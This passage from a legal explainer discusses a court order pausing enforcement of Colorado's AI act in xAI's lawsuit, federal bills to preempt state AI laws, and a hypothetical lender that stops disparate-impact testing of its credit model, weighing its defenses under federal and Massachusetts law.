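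#### The April order

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a request to pause the case. His order bars the attorney general from opening investigations or starting enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session, including Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14.

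Lawyers have interpreted xAI's deadline differently. The company has 28 days to file its motion after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing" the 2024 act or legislation that replaces it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new statute to reach a June 11 deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reported that either final rules or new legislation could start the 28-day period. The National Law Review counted from final rules, which fits the wording better. As of November 16, xAI had filed neither the motion nor an amended complaint, and the court had not acted on the supposed June deadline.

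The effect could last well into 2027. If Colorado adopts its final rules on December 28, xAI would have until January 25 to file its motion. If the court then ruled on April 30, the order would cover violations through May 14. Because the order covers violations based on when they occur, it would, read literally, permanently stop the attorney general from pursuing Larkmoor for failing to send a notice in February.

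Larkmoor would still be unwise to ignore the act. The order doesn't suspend the act's duties, and as of November 20 Zweifel-Keegan was treating January 1 as the compliance deadline. The attorney general could ask the court to lift or narrow the order, especially if xAI missed its deadline. Larkmoor isn't a party to the case and might have no right to insist on the order's protection. The order doesn't cover discrimination lawsuits or enforcement of Colorado's privacy act.

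#### What remains of xAI's claims

The replacement statute removed most of what xAI had challenged. The legislature dropped the duty of care and the requirement that developers report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler. It also dropped the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption.

| Original claim | Target under the 2024 act | What xAI could still argue |
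|---|---|---|
| Free speech | The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | That the required notices and documentation compel speech |
| Equal protection | Impact liability and the diversity exemption | Very little |
| Commerce Clause | Effects on companies and AI models outside Colorado | That the act still reaches too far beyond the state |
| Due process | Vague terms | That "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" are too vague |

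The Commerce Clause argument has some factual basis because the new act can protect people who live outside Colorado if a company evaluates them for an opportunity in the state. But the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states. The vagueness argument depends partly on whether the attorney general's final rules define the terms clearly.

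xAI may also struggle to show that the new act harms it. The act excludes language systems used only to give information or produce content that plays no part in decisions. It also excludes developers whose products end up in covered systems without their actual knowledge. If Larkmoor used Grok to answer questions about ovens, xAI would owe it nothing under the act. xAI would have a better case if it marketed a version of Grok for credit scoring.

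### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president and the FTC, has the power to displace state AI rules, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed a law doing so. It came closest in 2025, when the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban that July.

The main House proposal of 2026 is narrower. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech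 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then, there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

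#### What a bill would do to Larkmoor's duties

The effect on Larkmoor would depend on whether a law displaced rules for building AI or rules for using it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft's target as state laws "related to AI development". A wholesaler that scores its own customers is mainly a user, although it also built its credit model, so it might argue that some state duties concern development. The 2025 ban was much broader because it expressly covered automated decision systems, including those that produce scores. The table gives the likely effects of each approach:

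| State law | A law limited to AI development | A ban like the one in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General privacy rights, such as deletion | Stand | Mostly stand |
| Rights to opt out of profiling | Mostly stand | At risk |
| Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions | Notices and reviews mostly stand; developers' documentation duties at risk | Mostly suspended |
| Civil-rights laws | Stand | Stand where they treat software and people alike |
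| New York's pricing disclosure | Probably stands | At risk, because it singles out algorithms |
| Bans on pricing from personal data | Probably stand | Uncertain; a ban that applies however the seller sets the price is safer |

The distinction between general laws and AI laws would cause many disputes. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules apply whether a manager or a model rejects a bid, so they would probably survive even the broad approach. A separate federal privacy law could weaken state privacy rights more. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan 2024 proposal that stalled in committee, would have replaced most comprehensive state privacy laws but preserved state civil-rights and general consumer-protection laws.

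Bills expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. The parties' disagreement over how much protection a national law should provide in exchange for preempting state laws may therefore matter more than whether they want such a law. Companies shouldn't wait for Congress to act before preparing for January 1.

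### A national lender that stops testing

Calder Finance, a fictional nonbank lender, uses one credit model for personal loans in 40 states. It used to test the model for disparate impact every three months, which cost $180,000 a year. When the new Regulation B took effect in July 2026, Calder canceled the tests, and a manager wrote that disparate impact was "no longer a legal issue".

Suppose Calder retrains the model in 2027, and it starts to penalize applicants with prepaid phone plans. Over the next year, Calder approves 60 percent of white applicants in Massachusetts and 36 percent of the state's 5,000 Black applicants. A model without the phone input would have approved 43 percent of the Black applicants and led to the same losses. Calder therefore refused about 350 more Black applicants (7 percent of 5,000) than it needed to.

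The state's attorney general sues under Massachusetts law. Calder has several possible defenses based on federal law, and most of them are weak.

#### The change to Regulation B

Calder could comply with both federal and state law by dropping the phone input. It would argue that federal law no longer recognizes disparate impact in credit, but the bureau has only stopped recognizing such claims. Regulation B does not require lenders to use inputs with an unjustified impact.

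The Equal Credit Opportunity Act preserves state credit-discrimination laws unless they are inconsistent with it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can decide whether a state law is inconsistent, but not find it so if the bureau determines that the law gives applicants greater protection. Lawyers for Massachusetts would argue that disparate-impact liability plainly gives applicants greater protection.

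The act's good-faith protection covers only federal liability, so it won't help Calder against state claims either. Even against a federal claim, Calder could rely only on binding rules and certain official interpretations. The FTC's decision not to bring disparate-impact cases is an enforcement choice, which a later commission could reverse.

#### Executive orders and the FTC's proposal

The federal orders against disparate impact and state AI laws don't displace Massachusetts law, and neither does the FTC's proposed statement. Removing the phone input doesn't make the model deceptive, especially since the alternative predicts losses equally well.

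#### Credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's preemption clause lists the subjects it covers, and lending discrimination isn't one of them. Calder would have a better preemption argument if Massachusetts also accused it of omitting information from its refusal notices after using a credit report. Even if that argument succeeded, the discrimination claim would continue.

#### Equal protection

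Calder could argue, as the federal government did in Colorado, that the state is forcing it to manage its approvals by race. This is its most serious defense, because the Supreme Court hasn't decided how far equal protection limits disparate-impact laws. But instead of demanding equal approval rates, the state can make a much safer case by showing that one input caused much of the gap and proposing a replacement that applies to everyone.

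#### If Calder were a national bank

A national bank would have more protection from state law, because federal banking law overrides state consumer-finance laws that prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's powers. The bank could therefore argue that a state was trying to redesign its underwriting.

A bank that had stopped testing would still risk being sued. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general wanted to know why several national banks charged minority borrowers higher interest rates. The Supreme Court held that the state couldn't demand the banks' records through its own subpoenas but could sue to enforce its fair-lending law. Such a bank might therefore get less warning of a problem than Calder would, because the state's first formal step could be a lawsuit.

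#### What the decision to stop testing costs

Massachusetts can seek up to $5,000 for each violation of its consumer-protection law if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. If a court treated each of the 350 refusals as a violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million, or the cost of almost ten years of testing. The manager's note would hurt Calder because it shows that the company once looked for this problem and chose to stop. A court might also order refunds, new tests or changes to the model.

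Federal law would have let Calder keep testing, and Calder could have responded to the result by removing the phone input for all applicants nationwide.
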